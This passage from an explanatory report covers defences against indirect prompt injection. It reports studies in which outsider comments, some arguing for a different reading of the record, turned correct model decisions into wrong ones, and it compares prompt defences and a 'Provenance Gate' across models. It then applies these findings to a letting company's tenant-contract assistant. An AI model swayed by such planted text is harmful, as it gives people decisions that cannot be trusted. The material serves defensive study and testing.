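With the original documents and no additions, the rates were 54% and 26%. The warning combined with the criteria recovered over half of the loss on Opus and none of it on Sonnet, although both models come from the same developer. Only the criteria by themselves clearly helped both models, perhaps because they gave the model something to judge by. But Paeng didn't test the additions on the original documents. The criteria could change the target's rate even without an attack, so it isn't clear how much of the distortion they removed. A builder should therefore test every defence on clean documents too.

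Wang and colleagues compared prompt defences on six models, including Jev, that return only a probability, a choice or a score. They attacked the models with comments labelled as coming from outsiders. The comments argued for a different reading of the facts already in the record, without giving commands or adding facts. They turned 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones, compared with 47% to 67% for the other five models.

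The researchers then replayed the successful attacks against four prompt defences. One added a statement that the comments were unverified opinions, one put delimiters around the comments, one replaced every space in them with a marker, and one repeated the task after them.

| Model | Successful attacks replayed | Blocked by a rule | Blocked by delimiters | Blocked by marked spaces | Blocked by repeating the task |
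|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75 | 41 | 43 | 37 | 31 |
| laya | 29 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| kev-0.8B | 52 | 3 | 6 | 27 | 13 |
| kev-4B | 44 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| kev-9B | 43 | 17 | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| strands | 57 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 13 |

Marking the spaces worked best on three models and worst on kev-9B, a larger version of one of the three. The rule that blocked over half of the attacks on Jev blocked only 2 of 57 on strands. A builder who chose a defence based on Jev's results would have left strands almost unprotected.

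Testing a defence by replaying old attacks also overstates how much it protects. When Wang and colleagues let the attack adapt to each defence on Jev, the prompt defences reduced its success by only 24–38%, whereas they blocked 41–57% of replayed attacks.

### A check that doesn't read the outsider's text

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called the Provenance Gate, which relies on where each piece of text came from. The application labels every entry as authorised or unauthorised, and the gate works as follows:

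1. Get the model's decision on everything, including the outsiders' comments.
2. Get its decision on the record and the authorised entries only. This is the trusted decision.
3. If the two differ, the comments must have caused the change, so keep the trusted decision and report the attempt.
4. If an authorised entry changed the decision, ask the model whether that entry changed the facts or the rule for deciding. Send a changed rule to a person.

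The gate also sends a case to a person when the trusted decision falls exactly between two answers. The gate needs at most one extra query.

The gate stopped every replayed attack on all six models because it keeps outsiders' comments out of the input that produces the final decision. Their wording therefore can't affect the decision, however persuasive it is and whichever model is used. The proof assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input and that the labels are right. The gate doesn't stop an attacker who can write into the trusted record.

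The results are weaker evidence about model families, because four of the six models are built on Qwen and none writes ordinary answers as Claude, GPT and Gemini do. The argument from the design should apply to those three too, but nobody appears to have tested the gate on cited answers.

The share of authorised changes that the gate wrongly held or escalated did vary between models. In a separate test with 18 records, each with one authorised change of fact, the gate accepted all the changes on Jev. On kev-0.8B, the smallest version of kev, it wrongly held or escalated 45.5% of them, because the model mistook changed facts for changed rules. The figure was 6.2% on strands and zero on the other three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a weak model causes extra escalations instead of letting manipulation through. That is plausible, but it rests on one model and a few cases, and laya,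 which did about as badly as kev-0.8B on the original questions, had no such escalations.

The gate doesn't guarantee that the trusted decision is correct either. In the same test, final accuracy ranged from 70.3% on kev-0.8B to 96.7% on Jev. The gate also discards every useful comment from an outsider unless an authorised person adopts it.

The letting company could adapt the idea by asking each question about a tenant's contract twice, once with all three documents and once without the guide. Code would compare the notice periods in the two answers. If they differed, for example 30 days and 60 days, the company would show the answer based on the lease and the handbook, and log the guide for review. The company had planned to remove the guide only after a check failed. Comparing answers would also catch a 30-day answer that passed every check because it quoted the guide accurately. This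 method works only where code can extract a definite value, such as a number or a date, to compare. It can't help with questions that can be answered only from an outsider's document.

### After a change of model

An exact search for a quotation works the same way for every model, but the number of correct answers it blocks can vary widely between models. In the veterinary study, exact matching on the cited lines accepted most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts but fewer than half of Mistral Small 4's. If the letting company switched to a model that paraphrases inside quotation marks, tenants would still be safe from the altered clause, but many would get no answer. A support check depends on two models, so changing either one requires a new test.

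Published experiments are little help in predicting how a new model will behave, because Guo's laundering rates and the effect of planted text on grading both varied widely between models.

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so the company should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and run a small part of the test every week either way. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that anyone solves permanently. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs attacks that adapt to the model against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

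The letting company can't match that, but it can keep its paired questions, add each attack that staff find in the logs, and run the full set before it adopts a new model. It should compare the new model with the old one question by question and read the answers that changed. Two models with the same total score may fail on different questions, and a new failure on notice periods would matter more to tenants than an improvement on cleaning duties.
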